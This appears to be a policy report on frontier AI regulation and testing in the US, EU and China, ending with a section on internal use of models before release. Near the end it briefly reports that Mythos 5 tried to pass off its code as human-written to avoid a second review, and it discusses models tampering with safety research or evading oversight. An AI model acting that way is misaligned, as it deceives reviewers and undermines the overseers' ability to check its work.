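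In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The statement was still a proposal in late November.

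The FRONTIER Act would affect testing more directly, because it covers many of the same subjects as the state laws and uses SB 53's computing threshold. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text of the revision is not yet public. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a floor vote in December, but if the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

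### Changed behaviour or changed lobbying?

Trump signed the December order three weeks before SB 53 took effect, which gave developers a possible reason to put off complying. OpenAI nevertheless told Fortune in February that it was confident it complied with the law, and in May it published the governance framework. There is no clear sign that the threat of pre-emption shortened anyone's testing or delayed a system card. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards needs to do little more to comply, and ignoring the law in the hope that a court will overturn it would risk fines and bad publicity.

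The order's effect on lobbying is easier to see, though companies had begun asking for simpler rules before it. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. SB 53 adopted a small part of this idea by letting California accept equivalent federal standards, but only for incident reporting. Analysts said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that by May 2026 large technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a single national standard.

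Federal pressure may have influenced state legislators more than developers. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring published safety plans, 15-day incident reports and whistleblower protection. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back. Federal opposition did not deter Illinois, which passed its stricter law five months after the White House's message to Utah.

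### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The industry argues that state laws would make companies operating nationwide follow many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It does not measure what SB 53 costs a frontier developer, and most state AI laws concern other subjects, such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance.

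Matt Schruers, who heads the association, also warned that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would find compliance hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These concerns are reasonable for state AI laws in general but weaker against SB 53, which places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The state deadlines can also be compatible, since a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day limit too, provided the two states define incidents in similar ways.

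Supporters of state laws reply that companies already do most of what the laws require. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, and the Midas Project's founder called the law's minimum standard very low. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, found no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws. But if complying costs little because developers already do what the laws require, the laws also can't have added much testing. They help mainly by making it harder for careful developers to drop their commitments and by holding less careful ones to some published standard. Illinois's audits are an exception because they will add both cost and outside scrutiny.

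A single federal law could preserve these benefits while reducing duplication. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption of state laws would make it harmful overall. The revised FRONTIER Act would avoid that problem by letting states keep stricter rules, but companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules.

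## European market rules and late or withheld releases

The European Union's AI Act requires many of the same things as California's SB 53, but a single authority enforces its rules for frontier models across 27 countries and can have a model taken off the market. Companies and commentators often blame EU rules when a new AI product reaches Europe late or not at all. A rule was often involved in these cases, but there is little evidence that it was the AI Act.

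### Duties before a launch

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A developer that offers one in the EU must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that EU officials can also designate a model as posing one. The Act's threshold for training operations is a tenth of California's.

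Developers of AI models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce the risks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes these duties in more detail, with a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

Under the code, a developer carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of what people believe or do. The American order of June 2026 covers only hacking. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 but later signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation again for the European market.

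The developer sets its own limits for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability, and must leave a safety margin. If a model exceeds these limits, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before launching it. The developer doesn't need an official to approve the result first.

The code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators should have enough time, for example 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, they should also see the model's written reasoning and use a version with the fewest safeguards.

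This need not delay a launch much. In the testing formula, the hypothetical developer with a close rival would test for 3.7 weeks. The code's example of twenty business days is four weeks, so following it would add about two days if the outsiders worked alongside the company's own staff. A developer that called them in only after finishing its own tests would delay its launch by the full four weeks.

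The developer must have approved its safety framework at least two weeks before launch, and by launch it must give the Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies the decision to proceed. The report includes test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with the main justification. Even an on-time report may not reach officials until launch day, too late to influence the decision unless the developer has briefed them earlier.

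SB 53 requires developers to report to the public, while much of the European report goes only to the AI Office. Under the code, developers are expected to publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI signed only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, so it must find another way to show that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

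Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The Act still applies to Meta, but the company has given up the simplest way to show that it complies. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, even for signatories.

### Powers since August 2026

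The Commission could not enforce the duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

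The Commission intends to use its formal powers under the AI Act only when talking to developers fails. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission reportedly plans formal investigations, but it has not publicly ordered a frontier model off the market. The United States has no law written for ordering models off the market, but it had two of Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours.

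Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. This gave developers a reason to launch early, but OpenAI released GPT-5 five days too late to benefit, even though METR had already been testing it for weeks. OpenAI may have valued the last few weeks of work more than two extra years to comply, or it may not have been very worried about the Act's requirements.

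In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. A bank that uses a frontier model to assess loan applications therefore has more time to comply. Model developers gained little beyond a short extension, to 2 December 2026, for older systems that must start marking AI-generated content.

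### Products that came late

The table lists the best-known cases, drawn mainly from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) and GovAI's study of 375 releases. Most entries are assistants or features, and only a few are new frontier models.

| Product | First launch or announcement | Wait in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | About four months | Data protection, raised by the Irish regulator |
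| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 2024 | 71 days | No law publicly identified |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | Nine months, then only some countries | No law publicly identified |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | July 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | September 2024 | About four weeks | None; the press suspected the AI Act |
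| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | About five months | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Withheld | No specific law |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | September 2026 | Missing at launch, no date set | Competition law |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026, selected partners | Three months for the EU's cybersecurity agency | US restrictions and terms of access |

Data protection law caused the longest documented delay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies use personal data, including to train models. In June 2024 Meta said it would not launch its upgraded assistant in Europe for the time being. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had objected to the company's plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

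Meta was vaguer about why it was withholding its multimodal models, which handle images, sound and video as well as text. A spokeswoman blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. But Axios' *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU* reported that Meta still planned to offer Europeans a larger text-only model. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk depends on computing power, whatever kind of data a model handles. The exception for text is therefore easier to explain by a problem with personal data, such as people's photographs, than by a problem with the AI Act.

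Apple has cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals' products, as a reason for withholding Siri AI in Europe. Apple says the law, as regulators interpret it, would force the company to give any company's AI almost unlimited access to users' devices, including their messages and purchases. The European Commission answered that the decision was Apple's alone, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*.

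Apple offers Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers, and the Digital Markets Act's demands on Apple mainly concern its phones and tablets, which fits Apple's own explanation. The AI Act's new transparency rules, which ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* mentions as background to the dispute, fit less well because they would apply to Macs too. The Digital Markets Act doesn't fully explain the decision, however, because Apple also has a commercial interest in keeping rival assistants out and can use the missing features to put pressure on the Commission.

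The AI Act was an even less likely cause of the delay to ChatGPT's voice mode. Taylor Wessing describes the link as speculation in the press. The Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which could conceivably affect software that responds to a speaker's tone. But OpenAI announced the European launch on 22 October 2024, before the ban began to apply in February 2025.

### A count of 375 releases

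Delays are less common than well-known cases can suggest. GovAI found that 11% of the releases it studied reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause of 56 of the 68 late or missing releases in the two markets. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Britain has similar data protection law, so the text of the law can't explain why the EU did worse. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance from regulators on how the rules applied to language models.

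Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties for frontier models were already in force, the four companies delayed or withheld no public releases in the EU. GovAI suggests that companies now have better compliance teams and stronger reasons to sell everywhere, and that the data protection rules have become clearer. The study period ended before the Commission could issue fines, so the study can't show whether stronger enforcement has changed this.

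Even the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, affected only the web app. European developers could start building the model into their own products on the same day as American developers. Users in Britain never had to wait for the leading model.

### Five months without Mythos

European law had little to do with Europe's most serious recent problem with access to a frontier model. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview almost immediately after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe spoke to Politico, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model.

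The AI Act was of little help to the Commission. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. A rule that depends on market release can therefore leave officials with the least information about a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. However, it isn't entirely clear what counts as placing a model on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, even internal use can count if it is essential to a service the developer provides in the EU. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* adds that nobody knows whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in Europe but used to attack European computers.

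The US government was a larger obstacle. By May, White House officials had rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. At the end of that month, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

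They were still negotiating when the American export order of 12 June banned all foreign use. Even after the ban ended, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access around 10 September, more than three months after the offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that ENISA could use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

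European pressure may have helped ENISA get access in the end. In May, a Commission spokesman said that once the Commission's powers took effect in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers took effect. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before they did, so the powers can't have been the original reason.

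OpenAI cooperated sooner than Anthropic. In May it offered the Commission access to a model capable of hacking, while Anthropic was still withholding access to its own. By 11 September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), eight days after OpenAI's first partners received it. Both companies had signed the same code and faced the same EU law, so neither the code nor the law explains why OpenAI cooperated sooner.

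Britain's early access also suggests that technical skill matters more than legal power. The Decoder argues that Europe lacked a testing body with UK AISI's standing. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring made it hard to attract specialists. UK AISI could pay above normal government rates and had more than 100 technical staff. The Commission and its research centre are now building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

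### Has the code changed testing?

The AI Act has most clearly affected what developers publish about their training data. Many have published the training summaries the Act requires, even though their transparency scores fell in 2025. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found large gaps in coverage and many vague documents. Google used a single summary for a broad family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that revealed differences between related models. Companies probably would not have written these summaries without the Act, but the summaries contain little about dangerous abilities.

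Most developers who share models openly have shown little response to the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, along with discussions and change records, up to early September 2026. They found about 1,500 items that mentioned the Act. Those who wrote about compliance tended to name who was responsible for it rather than explain how it was achieved. Few of these projects are frontier models, though, and a developer could comply without mentioning the law.

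Evidence of longer safety testing is weaker still. Anthropic had already signed the code when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 after one week of outside testing. Signing therefore did not immediately lead to four weeks for every tester, though the shorter period was not necessarily a violation, since the code allows less time where appropriate. METR's longer access to GPT-5 began before the Act's duties applied.

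The Commission says its talks with developers since 2025 were meant to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. Those talks are confidential, so they could have led to tests that outsiders don't know about. Google and xAI published model cards more punctually in late 2025. The code may be part of the reason, but there are other possible causes.

If the code does change testing, it will probably do so outside Europe too. When a developer tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon, the result applies in every market. A separate, weaker process for Americans would save little, because the developer would already have run the expensive tests. OpenAI's request that California accept the European code also suggests that the effect would spread, as does the company's single governance framework for both sets of rules.

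Outside groups have encouraged this too. METR (2025) published a free template for safety frameworks that covers many of the code's requirements, from risk levels to model reports. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the code's rules on outside evaluators with the practices of eight developers, including Chinese companies that had not signed it. When the code came out, CSET suggested that it might shape expectations worldwide. These examples suggest that the code has become a common reference point, but none of them identifies a test that a developer ran only because of it.

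### What the delays cost

Late access can be expensive. A commentary from Euronews (2025) estimates that major American technology products typically reach the EU three to five months late, which gives American firms a head start in learning to use them. In a survey by the trade group ACT, The App Association, delayed AI launches cost small technology firms in the EU and Britain an average of €94,000 to €322,000 each per year. The figures come from a group that campaigns on regulation, and a firm cannot easily know what it would have earned with a tool it never had. GovAI's figures suggest that most frontier models arrived on time, so the losses probably depend heavily on which products a firm wanted.

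The European consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb reply that developers should build products that respect people's safety and privacy from the start. This defence is reasonable for data protection, since a delay can give a regulator time to stop a company from using people's posts without a proper legal basis. But it doesn't justify slow or unclear answers from regulators, and Britain's lower rate of delay suggests that similar privacy rules can restrict access less.

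These delays also did little to reduce the risks that frontier testing is meant to address. Nobody appears to have used the 18-month wait for Meta's assistant to test whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the product was available in the United States throughout. A delay in one region does not protect it from attackers elsewhere, who can already use the model.

GovAI researcher John Lidiard wants policymakers to treat late access as a drawback when they design AI rules. Policymakers who want to reduce delays would do better to start with data rules than with the AI Act, because GovAI identified data rules as the main cause and the amendment to the AI Act left them unchanged. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that a separate proposal to make data rules more workable for AI developers was still before the European Parliament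 in July 2026. Markeviciute also warns that the EU's review of its copyright rules could create new delays if it leads to rigid requirements.

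## Registration before release in China

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, officials test the model's answers themselves and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. Neither the American review nor the European AI Act requires this. In 2023 this requirement delayed releases for months. The process has since become lighter, but officials still mostly test for content the government forbids.

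### From filing to launch

China's registration requirement comes from interim measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. According to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The measures exempt internal use and research, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, so a developer can use its own model without filing.

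The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, runs the process. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reconstructs the process from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. A company usually begins by filing a description of its algorithm, a step that is largely a formality left over from 2022 rules on recommendation systems.

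A public generative model then goes through a harder process. The company sends the regulator a report on its own tests, along with its blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives accounts to provincial officials, or possibly outside agencies working for them, so they can try the model. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but these rounds of testing can continue for a long time.

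Experts have disagreed over whether China's registration requirement amounts to a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the 2023 approvals were "essentially licenses" and that companies delayed releases for three to six months. He thinks the process has since become more like registration, though the tests still take a lot of staff time.

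Current waiting times are hard to establish. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates two to five months or more for the algorithm filing alone, which is the step Bit Wise's sources considered easy.

### Test questions and pass marks

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what companies should test. It is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's English translation of the standard, lists 31 risks. Eight concern political or illegal content, from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright; violations of individual rights, such as privacy; and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine.

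| Test | Size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers free of the 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops companies from passing the others with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject should fail.

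The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. A question about bombs might count under terrorism, but the test would only show whether the model gave an acceptable answer, not what it could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. The pass mark also suits offensive content better than dangerous knowledge. A model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which would be far too many if they contained usable instructions for a weapon.

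After an important update to a service, the standard requires only a new in-house assessment, so updating it should take less time than launching it did. CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when competition is fierce and models change quickly.

### Faster approvals and open weights

Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, is an example of the early delays. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after approval. The five-and-a-half-month wait is within Sheehan's range, although Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve the product.

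Officials then came under pressure to move faster. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was struggling to keep up with filings, and in August 2024 its head promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs. By that month the CAC had accepted 190 models, or about 16 a month since the measures took effect. The total reached 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted 133 of these in September and October 2026, or about 67 a month, roughly four times the earlier rate.

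The higher total shows that the CAC handles more filings, but not necessarily that each one takes less time, because the number of applications may have grown just as fast. The regulator doesn't publish unsuccessful filings or waiting times. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the total differs from the number of models or companies. A simpler route has probably helped the CAC, since an app that only calls a model already on file needs just local registration. By the end of October, 955 apps had registered this way.

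Registration has had little visible effect on the release of open-weight models. Scientific American reported that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day of its launch, the model had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's rules on generative AI are most developed for services hosted in the country. Someone abroad who downloads a model's weights is not using such a service, but a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights is offering one. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the company will probably need a full filing if it changes the weights or runs its own modified copy. Approval can therefore delay a product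 in China while people in other countries are already using the same model.

Officials could still stop a developer from publishing weights. Webster infers that they saw no unacceptable risk in Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2. But on 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding advanced AI to China's export-control list. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), took at least 10^26 operations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten.

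The proposal would exempt technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, considers it an open question whether this will be just paperwork or a new means of control. Comments on the proposal closed on 15 November. For now, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies, but Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the scope of that duty is unsettled.

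The draft may already be affecting release dates. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that its exemption for existing models gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Developers may shorten their tests to meet that deadline, as the testing formula predicts for any rule with such an exemption.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

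The draft would also ban exports of AI that is especially good at writing malicious code and evading defences. Enforcing this ban would require tests of hacking ability, which the filing process did not include when Sheehan described it in the summer of 2026. He expected the CAC to add them. The regulator had just made the developer MiniMax introduce safeguards against generating malicious code.

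Chinese officials were discussing frontier risks before they began regulating them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that a government-backed framework called for a national AI safety assessment system. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, recorded a third version of the framework in September 2026 and a warning from the regulator about loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that the authorities still focused on content.

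Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, provides the clearest case of a Chinese developer delaying a release for safety. On 14 August 2026 it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model, and Z.ai published its scores on two hacking benchmarks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

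Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary protection with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. People can remove a model's safeguards once they can download it, so the two weeks were useful mainly for what Z.ai and its partners learned and fixed in that time.

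There is less evidence of such testing at other Chinese developers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own risk framework and results from frontier evaluations, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic safety pledges. It also received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France, so weak safety practices are not limited to China.

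These surveys depend heavily on what companies publish, a problem that direct tests of the models avoid. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. Concordia AI runs its own tests on models from 15 developers worldwide, covering hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

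Asia Society found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, they will test mainly for acceptable content, because that is what the regulator requires. Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving developers with too little computing power for safety tests. That is plausible, but Chinese companies also want the restrictions lifted for commercial reasons.

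### Would delay hand China the lead?

Opponents of safety rules in the United States often argue that any delay would let China overtake the country. When the government shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, one person told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at American infighting. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) observed that much of the debate was about a future Chinese model taking the United States by surprise, since current ones were less of a concern.

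The argument depends first on the size of the American lead. Webster says the consensus in Silicon Valley is roughly six months, so a 30-day review would use up about a sixth of that lead. The loss would not grow with each new model if developers kept working on the next one during the review. A review that slowed development would be worse, because the delays could add up.

The argument also depends on Chinese developers keeping up their pace if American releases slowed. Some of their progress may come from studying released American models, in which case an American delay would slow them as well. They also have less computing power. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the figure of around 10^26 that Colville gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a month of review would not close that gap.

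The risk of losing customers is more immediate. Shen (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the suspension of Fable 5 raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 an opening. A company that rebuilds its products around a Chinese model may not switch back. But a delay before launch would be less disruptive than that suspension. Available substitutes also weaken the safety case for delay, as Commey argues.

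Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to satisfy officials before launching public chatbots, and they have still come closer to the American frontier. This partly counters the claim that pre-release checks make a country fall behind in AI. But the Chinese checks have become lighter and don't stop foreigners from downloading the weights, so an American review that had to finish before a model's first release anywhere would restrict developers more.

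The Chinese process could become stricter as models improve. The think tank IAPS expects China to have a model comparable to Claude Mythos by February 2027, ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sheehan predicts that the Chinese government would then secure its own systems and critical infrastructure first, let selected companies do the same, and only later allow a full open-weight release. If that happened, American developers would lose less of their lead from a similar delay in the United States. But no Chinese rule yet requires this sequence, and Z.ai's two-week delay was its own decision.

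## Use of new models inside the company before release

Most of the rules described so far take effect when a developer releases a model. Before then, the developer's staff can use it for weeks or months, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model in internal use may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and use other models. A rule that delays release may lengthen this period, because staff can keep using the model while customers wait.

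A model can do damage inside the company that develops it. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers how a model might tamper with its developer's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic reports that it has already seen milder problems, including a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

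Internal use may also increase a developer's lead over its rivals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. But *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as saying that early claims of major research contributions by the model "have not held up", so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Customers get less of this advantage because Fable 5's filters send requests for help building frontier models to an older model.

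### How long the period lasts

Developers rarely publish the date on which their staff started using a model. The table shows what is known.

| Model | First internal use | First launch outside the company | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023, general release | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | 42 days |
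| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Before release, date unpublished | 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Date unpublished | 3 September 2026, partners first | Probably two months at most |

The entries for GPT-4, the Opus models and GPT-5.5 come from *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The rough estimate for Astra assumes that staff could not use the model until pretraining ended, around July according to *GPT 6*, a commentator's tracker.

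OpenAI's six months of internal use of GPT-4 were probably the same six months that it said it spent on safety work, so a long period of testing can also be a long period of internal use. The gap between internal use and release can be even longer for the public. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days when customers first got a model of its class, with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. The government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 gave OpenAI up to 13 extra days with a model that most customers could not use.

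### What the rules require before release

The White House order of June 2026 bases its 30-day review window on the date a model is released to trusted partners, regardless of when internal use began. If Anthropic had given officials Mythos Preview for the full 30 days before its partner launch, they would have received it on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did. The order does not limit what staff may do with a model before or during the review.

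California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter.

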